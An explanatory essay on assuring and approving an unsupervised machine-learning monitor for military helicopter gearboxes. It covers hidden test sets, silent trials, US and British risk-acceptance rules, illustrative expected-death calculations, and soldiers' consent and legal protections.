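Although the monitor was trained without labels, it needs a labelled test set that stays hidden from its developers, as in the Pentagon's manual. Hawkins and colleagues also want a separate team to collect this set with the aim of making the model fail.

The labels also need checking. AMLAS cites a medical study in which a model's errors fell by 30 per cent, in relative terms, when three eye specialists settled their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote. Two engineers could examine each stripped gearbox separately and then resolve any differences.

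The CAA detector's best-known success would not count as a hidden test. When GE Aviation ran the old data from the cracked Super Puma gearbox through the detector, one of its models showed a clear anomaly about 40 hours before the gearbox was removed, whereas the existing monitor had missed the crack altogether. But the developers knew about the case from the start, because it was one of the main reasons for the research programme.

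AMLAS has no separate step for finding shortcuts, such as the dependence on image noise that Kauffmann and colleagues exposed. Engineers can look for them by changing something that should not affect the model's output. One helicopter in the CAA trials produced many alerts, and when engineers swapped its data recorder with another aircraft's, the alerts moved with the recorder. An army could plan such a test by fitting two recorders to the same gearbox and comparing the scores.

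Explanations help too, though they can be incomplete. The CAA's detector showed how much each vibration reading contributed to an alert. For one persistent alert, no single reading seemed to be the cause. A different analysis traced it to an unusual relationship between two readings, each of which was normal on its own. Nobody found the reason for that relationship, and the engineers decided no action was necessary.

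The supplier should also train the model repeatedly, perhaps 20 times with different random seeds, and report both the average and the worst version's results on the internal test faults. It must then choose and freeze one version before the independent team opens the hidden set. If the team tested all 20 versions and the supplier kept the best, the hidden faults would have been used to design the model. AMLAS does not require repeated runs, and the CAA programme offers only indirect evidence about how retraining affects results. GE Aviation rebuilt all its models with an improved technique between the two trials, and the six faults that only the new detector had flagged in the first trial still stood out clearly.

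### Integration tests and silent trials

Next, engineers test the monitor as part of the whole maintenance system. AMLAS requires a set of realistic scenarios for this. One could be a gearbox change, since maintenance often shifts the vibration abruptly. Users of the CAA detector could reset its trend baseline after such work to clear the resulting alert. An army should find out what happens if a mechanic forgets to reset the baseline, or resets it when the replacement gearbox is faulty. Engineers could also feed a recording of a real crack into the system and check whether an inspection appears on a mechanic's list of jobs.

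A silent trial comes next, in which the monitor runs on real flights but nobody acts on its output. This keeps the monitor from influencing which gearboxes mechanics choose to open. AMLAS calls this a shadow deployment and suggests it while another, stable system remains in charge. The CAA's trials were not silent, because Bristow kept its older monitor running but also investigated the new alerts. In 2008 it replaced an accessory gearbox that the older monitor had not flagged.

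| | First trial, 2006 | Second trial, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Flying hours | 9,951 | 11,096 |
| Alerts from the older monitor | 1,381 | 1,749 |
| Alerts from the unsupervised detector | 1,484 | 1,509 |
| Published example cases | 15 | 15, including 3 from 2007 |
| Apparent faults that only the new detector flagged | 6 | 1 |
| Apparent faults that both flagged | 4 | 9 |
| Apparent faults that only the older monitor flagged | 1 | 0 |

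The older monitor's alert counts in the second trial are raw, without a new filter that operators could choose to use. The remaining example cases were false, premature or unexplained alerts. In one, a gear's tone was unusually weak from the start of monitoring, then rose to normal over about a month, and nobody discovered why.

The new detector raised an alert about once every seven flying hours, roughly as often as the system it was meant to improve. A stricter threshold would have cut its alerts in the second trial from 1,509 to 587 while still flagging 14 of the 15 example cases. GE Aviation had chosen that threshold for a three-month trial on British military Chinooks, so the method has had some military use. Knight also applied clustering and adaptive thresholds to millions of vibration readings from Chinooks.

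The example cases cannot be used to estimate a detection rate, because the researchers selected them. Five of the six faults that only the new detector flagged in the first trial were in sensors or recording equipment. Finding such faults is valuable, since a broken sensor can hide a crack, but it is weak evidence that the detector can find faults in gears. Confirmed mechanical failures were also scarce when the CAA extended the method to tail rotors, where its researchers had data on three.

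More seriously, Bristow could not obtain a single strip report on the suspect components during either trial. The researchers counted an alert as correct if the operator decided that maintenance was necessary and the readings then returned to normal. That is a reasonable test for a sensor, which engineers can swap while leaving everything else in place, but a poor one for a gearbox because, by the researchers' account, each gearbox has its own normal pattern of vibration. Replacing a sound but unusual gearbox could therefore also bring the readings back to normal.

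An army can get better evidence by arranging the strip reports before the trial begins. Suppose the illustrative monitor runs silently for 10,000 flights. It should raise about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the false-alarm rate at between roughly 0.8 and 1.2 per cent if flights are independent. But the army should expect only one faulty flight, and there is a 37 per cent chance of none, so the trial will provide almost no evidence about missed faults. Gearboxes that reach their scheduled overhaul during the trial can add evidence, because mechanics open them whether or not the monitor flagged them. Engineers can then compare each strip report with the monitor's sealed scores.

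If the scores are sealed, the monitor might correctly flag a gearbox that then fails in flight without anyone having seen the warning. The crew would have had the same protection as before the trial, but that would be little comfort. One compromise is to let a safety officer outside the trial team see the scores and intervene above a very high threshold, which the army sets in advance. The trial team would then analyse those cases separately, because the monitor influenced their outcomes.

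### When the US Army lets a monitor replace maintenance

The US Army calls the reward for a proven monitor a maintenance credit, meaning a change to the rules for inspecting or removing a part. The U.S. Army's *ADS-79D-HDBK, Aeronautical Design Standard* (2013) allows credits that follow a part's measured condition and actual use, provided that the aircraft's baseline risk does not increase. A further revision followed in 2016. Cruce and Lewis describe the evidence that an earlier version, from 2009, called for:

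1. Engineers generally strip at least five examples of the component and confirm that their condition matches the monitor's readings. The Army can then lengthen the time between overhauls in steps, up to twice the current limit.
2. The monitor correctly detects at least three cases of every credible way the component can fail. These can be natural faults or ones that engineers created on purpose.
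3. After further step-by-step extensions, the Army can drop the fixed overhaul interval and replace the part only when its condition requires it.

The detection algorithms should find at least 90 per cent of early faults, with a false-alarm rate of no more than 5 per cent. If a monitor misses a fault, engineers have to find the root cause, correct it and strip more components before any further extension.

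The steps are sensible because they limit how much the Army relies on the monitor at any time. The numbers are less convincing, because by the usual calculation three detections out of three show only that the detection rate is at least about 37 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The handbook's statistical argument is instead about signal strength. With three cases, engineers can confirm that a fault changes the reading if the change is at least three standard deviations. This is good evidence that faults causing a change that large are detectable, but it does not show how many future cracks will become detectable in time.

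The limit on false alarms also depends on what the 5 per cent is a percentage of, and Cruce and Lewis use it in more than one way. Five per cent of healthy flights would be about 5,000 false alarms in the illustrative fleet. A far stricter standard is 5 per cent of the gearboxes that mechanics remove, which would allow only one sound gearbox in every 20 removed.

The hardest condition for an unsupervised monitor to meet is the one about every credible failure. If the illustrative gearbox can fail in eight credible ways, the army needs at least 24 detections, spread across all eight. It has nine, all of cracked gears. Faults that nobody expected cannot be on the list of credible failures, so the army gets no credit for the chance that the monitor will catch them. This seems right, since an inspector who opens a gearbox might also notice an unexpected fault.

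### Conditions for withdrawal

Approval should include the conditions that would end it. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, most of whom worked in the Pentagon's AI office, make a system's assured status depend on continuing work to maintain it. They call for new checks at intervals or after particular events. For the gearbox monitor, the army might suspend approval if any of these illustrative events occurs:

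- Mechanics find a fault that the monitor should have flagged.
- The monitor raises 20 or more false alarms in 1,000 flights, when the expected number is 10. Chance alone would cause this only about 0.3 per cent of the time.
- Somebody changes the recorder or the software, or the fleet moves outside the tested conditions.
- Strip reports stop arriving.

The last condition matters because a monitor without labels can fail unnoticed. AMLAS requires a log of erroneous outputs, and in some systems the errors are easy to spot. If a pedestrian vanishes from one video frame and reappears in the next, the software has probably made a mistake. But when a monitor misses a crack in a gearbox, the gearbox appears healthy until somebody opens it. If strip reports stop, a record of zero missed faults is no longer evidence that the monitor is catching them.

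### The weakest link in the gearbox case

If the army did all this work, its case might look as follows. All the evidence is illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 per cent of healthy flights raise an alarm | About 100 false alarms in 10,000 silent flights | Strong in the tested conditions |
| Few training gearboxes were faulty | 30 random strip reports without a fault | Moderate |
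| The score depends on the gearbox, not the recorder | Matching scores from two recorders on each of several gearboxes | Strong for recorders, weak for other shortcuts |
| An alarm leads to an inspection | A recorded crack, replayed through the whole system | Strong |
| **The monitor catches natural cracks early enough** | **9 of 10 known faults flagged** | **Weakest link** |

More flights would strengthen the first claim but would strengthen the last very little, because it needs evidence from more gears with cracks, either natural or realistically machined. The CAA programme had the same gap after more than 21,000 flying hours, so a well-run trial can still leave it unfilled.

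Whether the gap should block approval depends on how the army intends to use the monitor. If the monitor only adds inspections, the army can accept an uncertain detection rate, because routine inspections will still find the 5 faults they find today. If the supplier wants to cancel the routine inspections, the whole case depends on the detection rate, which is its weakest claim, and the authority should refuse.

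### Confirmation bias and independent challenge

Critics object that an assurance case invites confirmation bias. The people who write one start from the claim that the system is safe, usually want approval, and look for evidence that fits. This happened with the RAF's Nimrod, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for decades.

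The CAA trials show a milder form of the problem. GE Aviation developed the detector, chose which alerts Bristow would investigate in the second trial, and wrote the report that the published paper draws on. The paper concludes that the detector improved fault detection, although nobody had looked inside the suspect gearboxes. The conclusion may well be true, but a sceptical reader would want to see the strip reports before accepting it.

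The usual safeguard is to have independent people challenge the evidence. Hawkins and colleagues require the people who verify a model to be sufficiently independent of its developers, with greater independence for more critical systems. An army can also have the argument for approval challenged, by paying a separate team to write the best case against it. That team might point out, for instance, that an alert disappearing after a gearbox is replaced doesn't prove the gearbox was faulty, because replacing a sound one can have the same effect.

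The challengers need access to the whole case. Kapusta and colleagues warn that specialist reviews can each approve a system while missing a danger outside the scope of each. A safety board may check a robot's mechanical reliability while a security team looks for familiar software flaws, and neither considers whether manipulated sensor data could cause an unsafe movement.

Independent challenge is a good way to counter biased reasoning, but it cannot make up for missing evidence. If nobody has opened the gearboxes, neither the supplier nor the challengers know how many cracks the monitor missed. The authority then needs a rule for who bears the burden of proof, and the safest is to keep every inspection until the supplier has shown that the monitor can replace it.

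## Weighing the risk to soldiers against the benefit

Keeping every inspection until the supplier has proved its case is a sound rule, but the army still has to decide whether the monitor is worth adding, since false alarms can also lead to deaths, and whether the inspectors' time might eventually do more good elsewhere. Somebody in authority must then accept the residual risk, the risk that remains after all the safety measures. The Pentagon's official method sorts risks by severity and probability to determine who must sign, but it is a poor guide to whether an unsupervised monitor makes soldiers safer, because that depends on a detection rate nobody knows well. Estimating the lives saved and lost is also rough, but it shows which unknowns matter.

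### Severity, probability and a signature

The method comes from MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). For each hazard, engineers first choose a severity. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill or totally disable somebody, or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. It is marginal if it could make somebody miss a day's work or cost at least $100,000, and anything smaller is negligible. Each category also covers a degree of environmental damage. The engineers then choose a probability and look up the level of risk in the table.

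| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely to occur sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: so unlikely that it may never occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

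A sixth level, "eliminated", applies only once the hazard has gone, which training and warnings cannot achieve. A gearbox that can crack in flight therefore carries at least a medium risk, however good its monitor is. The standard also ranks remedies by effectiveness. Warning devices such as the monitor come fourth of five, below choosing a design without the hazard, altering the design to reduce the risk, and adding equipment that interrupts the accident. The catastrophic category has no upper limit, so a crash that kills a crew of four falls in the same category as one that kills thirty passengers.

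An official must accept the risk before the army exposes anybody to it. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering, sets out who signs:

- **Low and medium risks:** the program manager.
- **Serious risks:** an official at the level of the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes.
- **High risks:** the component acquisition executive, who heads purchasing for a whole military department.

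The user's representative must formally agree before an official signs off on a serious or high risk. The standard defines this representative as a command that represents the equipment's users or, in a test, the command responsible for the people at risk. The representative must act at the same level as the official who signs. This is an important protection for soldiers, because the officials who sign belong to the organisation buying the equipment.

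In *MIL-STD-882E*, a contractor's briefing on the policy of the time, Gill (2012) writes that an official's acceptance of a risk holds only for a particular configuration and environment. Acceptance for flights in temperate climates would therefore not cover flights in the desert. If a risk turns out to be higher than the army thought, an official must accept it again or ground the fleet, which is generally unacceptable to the forces that need the aircraft. Gill recommends that the new acceptance set a deadline for reducing the risk.

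Since the Pentagon wrote these rules, all three military departments have replaced program executive officers with portfolio acquisition executives, according to Cooke's *Top cover and clear metrics*. As of September 2026, the Department of War's list showed no changes to the instruction. The new executives presumably sign for serious risks, since the instruction refers to a level of official. They are also meant to have more freedom to trade requirements for speed, as part of a shift to "calculated risk-taking" that Army Times' *Pentagon wants calculated risk culture in weapons buying revamp* (2025) describes. One person may therefore have to judge a monitor's risk while under pressure to field it quickly, which makes the user's agreement more important. Yet the standard defines the user's representative for fielding through a requirements process that the Pentagon replaced in January 2026,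 according to DAU's log.

Local practice can also differ. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI 91-202 AFMCSUP AEDCSUP*, a May 2026 supplement for one test complex, allows the complex's commander to accept a high risk without consulting anyone outside the complex. Two headquarters are told of the decision within five working days.

### The British test and the field commander's decision

In Britain the central test is whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal interpreted "reasonably practicable" to mean that an employer may leave out a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. British military aviation applies this test and also judges whether the risk is tolerable at all.

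The American standard also requires engineers to reduce a risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow. The main difference is that an American programme can stop once the right official accepts the risk, whereas a British one must still take any further measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, even if the risk is already modest. The British rule therefore favours adding a cheap monitor. It also makes an existing inspection hard to drop, because an army can hardly claim that something it already does is impracticable.

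A commander can't use either test to decide what to do with one helicopter on one night. For that decision, American commanders have *ATP 5-19* (2021), a U.S. Army manual on risk management in operations. Staff identify and assess hazards, develop controls, put them into practice and supervise the results. They rate probability and severity in words, as a U.S. Army article on the method explains. According to The Griffon's *Enhance Decision Making*, they assess the risk again after choosing controls, and the responsible commander decides how much risk to tolerate.

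Suppose the monitor flags a helicopter just as a wounded soldier needs evacuation, and no other aircraft is available. In the illustrative fleet, about one alarm in 112 is real. If one neglected fault in five causes an accident that kills four people, the expected loss from flying is at most 0.007 lives. The loss from this one flight is lower, because the one-in-five chance of an accident covers every flight until somebody finds the fault. The commander should fly if waiting would reduce the patient's chance of survival by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

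Few commanders will have time for such arithmetic, and the method may not work well even when they weigh the risks in words. *The Application of the U.S. Army RM Process Is Broken*, an article on a U.S. Army website, argues that risk management is not working effectively in the planning of operations. Gill explains that once equipment is in service, the operational decision to accept a serious or high risk in effect becomes the user's formal agreement, though the purchasing officials still sign. If commanders assess risks poorly, that agreement protects soldiers less than it seems to.

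### When nobody knows the probability

Suppose the illustrative fleet makes its 100,000 flights in a year. Inspection alone misses 5 gearbox faults a year, and one of them causes an accident. MIL-STD-882E describes each probability level twice, once for a single item and once for a fleet. If each helicopter makes 5,000 flights in its life, its chance of such an accident is about 5 per cent. That fits the single-item description "unlikely, but possible", so the risk is serious. Over 20 years, however, the fleet would have about 20 accidents. That fits the fleet description "will occur several times", so the risk is high and a more senior official must sign.

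Under the standard, numbers are preferable when suitable data exist. It generally defines "improbable" as less than one in a million but gives no unit, so the programme has to document its own definition. If the unit is a flight, inspection alone gives 10 accidents per million flights. Adding a monitor that catches 90 per cent of faults reduces this to one per million, exactly on the boundary, provided that inspection and the monitor miss faults independently. With slightly better performance, the risk would be medium and the program manager could sign alone. Otherwise it would remain serious and the user's representative would have to agree. A test on ten faults is too small to show which side of the boundary the risk falls on.

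Without suitable data, engineers rely on the verbal descriptions. They can therefore continue the process without knowing the detection rate, and can enter "remote" in the table whether they have tested the monitor on 300 faults or on none. A signatory who sees only the resulting level cannot tell how much evidence supports it.

The Department of Defense accepts that historical data cannot give the probability of software failure, so the standard relies on the level of rigour instead. If engineers leave that work unfinished on a monitor that can only add inspections, the program manager must decide whether to pay for it or prepare a formal acceptance of a medium risk. Relying on rigour makes sense for ordinary code because careful work removes mistakes. However, engineers could complete every required task and still have a learned monitor that catches only 40 per cent of cracks.

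The need to revise MIL-STD-882E has been recognised since at least 2023, when a presentation published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, noted that the standard had no guidance on machine learning. By 2024 a working group had identified 62 gaps in it, according to another NDIA presentation, and the Air Force expected to prepare a successor if reviewers recommended one. The Air Force's supplement of May 2026 still refers to MIL-STD-882E.

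Kapusta and colleagues argue that no one can prove a system is free of risk, so the test should be whether the remaining risk, including the risk that comes from understanding the dangers poorly, is unacceptable. For the gearbox monitor, the authority could apply this test by repeating every calculation with a pessimistic detection rate and checking whether the decision would change.

### Lives saved in the gearbox example

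To compare the options by expected deaths, we assume that one missed fault in five causes an accident and that each accident kills four people, so each missed fault causes an average of 0.8 deaths. Inspection misses half of the 10 faults. If the monitor misses one fault in ten, independently of the inspectors, the two together miss 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 faults on average. The table also shows a new theatre, where different conditions have cut the monitor's detection rate to 40 per cent. All the numbers are illustrative and cover 100,000 flights.

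| Arrangement | Missed faults at 90% detection | Deaths | Missed faults at 40% detection | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection alone | 5 | 4.0 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Inspection plus monitor | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Monitor replaces inspection | 1 | 0.8 | 6 | 4.8 |

At 90 per cent detection, adding the monitor to inspection saves 3.6 lives and replacing inspection with it saves 3.2. The choice matters more in the new theatre, where adding the monitor saves 1.6 lives but replacing inspection leads to 0.8 more deaths than having no monitor. At 61 per cent detection, about the lowest rate compatible with the test, replacing inspection saves about 0.9 lives.

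The accident rate and the number of deaths per accident are guesses, but they do not affect the ranking of the three arrangements. If each missed fault killed twice as many people, the deaths under all three would double. The guesses matter when the army compares the lives saved with something else, such as money. Suppose British officials valued preventing a death at £2 million and considered a cost grossly disproportionate if it exceeded three times the benefit. They would then have to add the monitor unless it cost more than about £22 million per 100,000 flights.

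### The harm from false alarms

These totals leave out the roughly 1,000 false alarms. Werner and colleagues note that how people use the system determines whether a false alarm or a missed fault matters more. If every false alarm grounds a sound helicopter, an average of one death per 280 or so groundings would cancel out the 3.6 lives saved.

That could happen in a war. Suppose one grounding in ten prevents a medical evacuation, and each missed evacuation raises the patient's chance of dying by 3.6 percentage points. Each grounding then causes exactly 0.0036 deaths on average, and the monitor saves no lives overall. At a training base with spare helicopters, groundings would cause almost no deaths. The monitor could therefore be worth having at the base but useless near the front, even if it detected faults equally well in both places.

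In the new theatre, adding the monitor saves only 1.6 lives, so one death per 625 groundings would cancel the gain. A very sensitive monitor can also do harm. In the milder of the two deserts described earlier, the old threshold caught almost every fault but flagged 20 per cent of healthy flights. That would mean about 20,000 groundings, and one death per 5,000 would cancel the gain.

The army can reduce this harm by changing how it responds to an alarm. A mechanic could first check the oil and the recent vibration trend quickly, and ground the helicopter only if something looks wrong. If the check clears nine in ten false alarms, about 100 false groundings remain. But if it also wrongly clears two in ten real faults, the lives saved by detection fall from 3.6 to about 2.9. Checking first is then better whenever a false grounding causes more than 0.0008 deaths on average, or one death per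 1,250 false groundings. That may well be true near a field hospital, but at a base with plenty of spare aircraft the army should ground the helicopter straight away.

### Do inspectors and the monitor miss the same faults?

The calculation so far assumes that the monitor is as likely to catch a fault that inspectors miss as one that they find, which may be wrong. A new crack sheds little metal and hardly changes the vibration, so both the monitor and the inspectors may miss it. The two may also complement each other, because some faults change the vibration well before an inspector can see anything.

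The benefit of adding the monitor depends only on the 5 faults that inspection misses. Let *s* be the share of those faults that the monitor catches, and *c* the average number of lives that a false grounding costs. Then, for 100,000 flights,

$$\text{lives saved} = 5 \times 0.8 \times s - 1{,}000 \times c$$

If we assume independence, *s* equals the overall detection rate. The next table shows how much the result could differ without that assumption. It leaves out the harm from false groundings.

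| Monitor's overall detection rate (illustrative) | Lives saved if the two miss different faults as far as possible | If their errors are independent | If they miss the same faults as far as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 40% | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0 |

The assumption makes little difference for a good monitor, which misses only one fault in total, but it can determine whether a poor monitor is worth using. A monitor that catches 4 faults in 10 saves nobody if inspectors would have found all 4 anyway, and any harm from false groundings then makes it worse than having no monitor.

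This affects which faults a test should include. If all ten known faults came from gearboxes that inspectors had already condemned, a score of 9 out of 10 shows how the monitor performs on the faults that matter least when it is used in addition to inspections. An army would learn more from cracks that routine inspections missed and that were found later, at overhaul or after an accident. Those cases are even rarer than other known faults, but engineers could machine small cracks and test the monitor only on those that inspectors fail to find.

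The calculation also assumes that inspectors remain as careful as before. Suppose a reassuring health score leads them to find only 3 faults in 10. If the monitor detects 90 per cent of faults, it and the inspectors together would miss 0.7 faults instead of 0.5, a small loss. In the new theatre they would miss 4.2 instead of 3, and the monitor would save only about 0.6 lives.

### When is more testing worth the delay?

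A test is worth waiting for if its result could change the decision and the better decision would save more lives than would be lost during the delay. If the fleet makes 100,000 flights a year and adding the monitor saves 3.6 lives a year, each month of delay means 0.3 more deaths on average. Where a false grounding does almost no harm, no plausible detection rate would make adding the monitor a mistake, so the army should add it now and measure the rate while inspections continue.

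The false-alarm rate could change the decision where groundings are dangerous. A silent trial of 10,000 flights would measure it fairly well but would take more than a month. If the monitor is as good as it seems, waiting that long to use it would lead to about 0.36 additional deaths on average. The army could avoid much of this loss by using the monitor at bases with spare aircraft while running the silent trial elsewhere.

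Replacing inspection with the monitor is different, because it would be a serious mistake if the detection rate were poor. Suppose the monitor already runs alongside inspection, and ending inspections would free enough helicopters for extra evacuations to save one life a year. If the monitor detects 90 per cent of faults, the faults it misses would cause 0.4 deaths a year, so ending inspections would save a net 0.6 lives. If it detects 40 per cent, they would cause 2.4 deaths, a net loss of 1.4 lives. Engineers think there is an 80 per cent chance that the higher rate is correct. All these numbers are illustrative.

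Dropping the inspections immediately then saves 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.2 lives a year on average. A perfect test would let the army drop them only if the monitor turned out to be good, which saves 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 lives a year on average. If the test takes six months, testing first saves 0.24 lives in the first year, slightly more than the 0.2 from dropping the inspections immediately. In every later year, it saves 0.28 more lives than dropping them immediately. Testing first is clearly better for a monitor that will serve for a decade. In a campaign that will end within six months, the result would come too late to help, and on these numbers the army would save more lives on average by dropping the inspections immediately.

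The test doesn't have to be perfect, and it can use far fewer than the 29 faulty gearboxes needed to support a claim of 90 per cent detection, because it only has to distinguish 90 per cent from 40 per cent. Suppose they test the monitor on ten faulty gearboxes and approve replacement if it flags at least seven. A monitor with 90 per cent detection would pass about 99 per cent of the time, and one with 40 per cent detection about 5 per cent. The gain after the test is about 0.46 lives a year, almost as much as with a perfect test. However, the ten faults would have to be representative of those in the new theatre, and detection rates between 40 and 90 per cent would be harder to classify.

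Waiting for accidents is a poor substitute for testing a monitor, because a year without accidents is only weak evidence that the monitor works. With inspection alone, the illustrative fleet already has a 37 per cent chance of getting through a year without a gearbox accident. A good monitor raises that to about 90 per cent.

### Present practice as the standard of comparison

The army is already taking a risk with these gearboxes, so the fair comparison is between that risk and the risk with the monitor. At its best, the monitor would reduce expected deaths from 4 to 0.4 per 100,000 flights. A reviewer who demanded zero risk would reject it because of the remaining 0.4, and expected deaths would stay at 4.

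Present practice here means what crews and mechanics do, which may differ from what the maintenance manual requires. Suppose a forward base is too dangerous or short of staff for routine inspections, so all 10 faults go undetected and are expected to cause 8 deaths. A monitor that detects only 40 per cent of faults would reduce this to 4.8, although it would be a bad replacement for working inspections. The comparison could also overstate the monitor's benefit if a supplier used a period of unusually poor inspections as the baseline.

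The monitor must at least improve on present practice, but that isn't enough to justify it, because the army may have better uses for the money. If a second routine inspection would find half of the faults that the first one misses, 2.5 faults would remain, causing 2 expected deaths. Adding the monitor instead would leave 0.4 expected deaths at home and 2.4 in the new theatre, so the monitor is the better choice at home and the second inspection is better in the new theatre. The British test would require the army to consider adding both the monitor and the second inspection.

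An average over the whole fleet can also hide a group of soldiers who are worse off. Suppose the monitor replaces inspection everywhere, and the fleet makes 80 per cent of its flights at home and 20 per cent in the new theatre. Missed faults fall from 5 to 2 per 100,000 flights overall, but rise from 5 to 6 for crews in the new theatre. The army therefore needs to compare the monitor with inspection separately for each theatre.

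## The duty owed to soldiers and the case for fielding quickly

If the monitor replaces inspection across the whole illustrative fleet, expected deaths fall from 4.0 to 1.6 per 100,000 flights, so the change is better if only total deaths count. But crews in the new theatre would face more missed faults than before, and they could object that the army was endangering them to free inspectors' time.

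They would have a strong case, because the army could keep inspections in the new theatre and drop them only at home. Expected deaths would then fall to about 1.1, and neither group would be worse off than before. If the theatre were too dangerous for inspectors, the army would not have that option and the complaint would be much weaker. The total also leaves out whether the crews knew about the risk, whether they could refuse it, and whether anybody has to answer to their families if the monitor fails.

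### Which dangers do soldiers accept?

Many people believe that soldiers accept the dangers of war but not avoidable danger from their own equipment. The reasoning can be set out in steps:

1. Soldiers accept the dangers that their missions require.
2. They do not thereby accept dangers that the army could remove at reasonable cost without weakening the mission.
3. If a feasible test would reveal a flaw in some equipment, the army could remove the danger from that flaw at reasonable cost.
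4. An army that skips feasible tests therefore exposes soldiers to dangers they never accepted.

The first step is doubtful for conscripts, but an army presumably owes people it has forced to serve at least as much care as it owes volunteers. One might object to the second step that a crew killed by a cracked gear suffers the same harm as one killed by an enemy missile, but the army chose only the gearbox.

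For an unsupervised monitor, the main difficulty is deciding which tests are feasible. It costs little to fit a second recorder to see whether the scores depend on the recorder, or to examine gearboxes that mechanics are already opening for overhaul, so an army would have little excuse for skipping these checks. But few armies could find 299 cracked gearboxes, so a duty to run feasible tests gives no reason to demand them. An army can therefore run every feasible test and still not know the monitor's detection rate. It then owes its soldiers an honest account of what it doesn't know and a way of using the monitor that doesn't depend on that rate.

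The philosopher Bradley Jay Strawser put the duty in a more general form in *Moral Predators*, a 2010 article on drones. Under his principle of unnecessary risk, anyone who orders another person to pursue a good goal must not, other things being equal, expose that person to a potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means could not. He concluded that if a drone can do a job as well as a piloted aircraft, an army has a duty to use the drone.

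The principle can count against delay as well as haste. A good monitor would prevent most of the deaths from faults that inspection misses, so an army that keeps it in the laboratory for another year may also be imposing unnecessary risk. Dropping inspections in the new theatre would impose unnecessary risk too, because the monitor detects only 40 per cent of faults there. Strawser also rules out means that violate the demands of justice. A change detector that flags harmless movements as hostile might protect a patrol by endangering civilians, which the benefit to the patrol would not justify.

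### Consent under orders

Doctors deal with much of this problem by asking the patient. *What does "informed consent" mean?*, a discussion card for British defence teams, takes four conditions from medical ethics: the person must be capable of deciding, have the relevant information, understand it, and choose freely. The card acknowledges that people give up some control over their lives when they enlist, but argues that limits remain. For example, there is now a consensus against medical experiments on soldiers without their consent. Where possible, soldiers should be able to decline an intervention.

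A companion case, *Remote Monitoring of Military Divers*, applies these ideas to an AI system that monitors a diver's body and performance in extreme conditions such as special operations. The system can warn the diver or a remote observer when the diver's judgement seems impaired. Before the operation, the diver would agree whether a person, an AI or both will do the monitoring, and whether the observer may take over decisions if the diver can no longer make them. The team expected complacency to undermine this arrangement, because people soon treat wearing the equipment as consent. One remedy was to require a physical check whenever the system starts with a new user or session, and to send random samples of the confirmations to an oversight process.

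This works less well for a helicopter. A diver can in principle decline a personal device, but one gearbox monitor serves everybody on board, including a wounded passenger who cannot give consent. Crews also fly under orders, and the consent card warns that people may agree to please a commander or fellow soldiers. A signature given under such pressure is poor evidence of a free choice. The user's representative, who must agree to the more serious risks, is a partial substitute but will probably not be on the helicopter.

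The army can more easily meet the information condition. According to the card, patients can consent to a new treatment with unknown risks if the doctor tells them what is unknown. Similarly, the army could tell crews that the monitor flagged 9 of 10 known faults, that its true detection rate could be as low as 61 per cent, and that nobody has tested it in the desert. Calling the monitor "extensively tested" instead would be misleading, and the West Point experiment suggests that trained soldiers would act on such a label.

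Giving crews a veto could also lead to deaths. The divers team noted that collision-avoidance systems were slow to reach fast jets, despite clear safety benefits, because pilots were reluctant to give up control. An army therefore has reason to answer crews' objections, and to change its plans when the objections are good, without letting each crew decide for itself.

### The unit that goes first

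Some unit has to use a new system before the others. Its members bear the early risks, while much of the benefit goes to units that receive an improved version later.

Suppose a squadron in the new theatre drops its inspections for a trial of 10,000 flights (the numbers are illustrative). At a detection rate of 40 per cent, its expected deaths rise from 0.40 to 0.48. Like the silent trial of the same length, this trial would reveal almost nothing about the detection rate, so the crews would be taking a risk for others who would gain little from it.

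If the squadron keeps its inspections and adds the monitor, it misses fewer faults than the squadrons still waiting. Its main burden is then about 100 false alarms, and the army could compensate by giving it first call on spare aircraft. Choosing the squadron by lot would be fairer than always choosing the same one, since every soldier would have the same chance of selection. But a lottery would not justify exposing the chosen squadron to a danger the army could have avoided.

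### Combat immunity in Britain

The UK Supreme Court's *Smith and others v The Ministry of Defence* (2013) concerned three deaths in Iraq. Friendly fire between British Challenger tanks killed Corporal Stephen Allbutt and seriously injured two other soldiers. The claimants argued that the ministry should have fitted equipment to identify friendly vehicles and show crews exactly where they were, and trained crews better in recognition. Privates Phillip Hewett and Lee Ellis died when bombs exploded beside their Snatch Land Rovers. Their relatives relied on the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights, and Ellis's daughter also sued for negligence.

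The ministry asked for the negligence claims to be dismissed without a trial. It relied partly on combat immunity, which excludes liability for negligence by people engaged in active operations against the enemy. By four votes to three, the UK Supreme Court let all the claims proceed. Lord Hope held in the leading judgment that the immunity does not extend to earlier decisions about training and equipment, made when "there is time to think things through". The tank claims therefore fell outside it. Ellis's negligence claim might have concerned decisions by local commanders during operations, so the court left the question of whether the immunity applied to it for a trial.

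The court did not find the ministry negligent. Lord Hope warned against duties that are "unrealistic or excessively burdensome" and accepted that soldiers can never be completely protected. The court also thought it far from clear that the relatives could prove a breach of the right to life.

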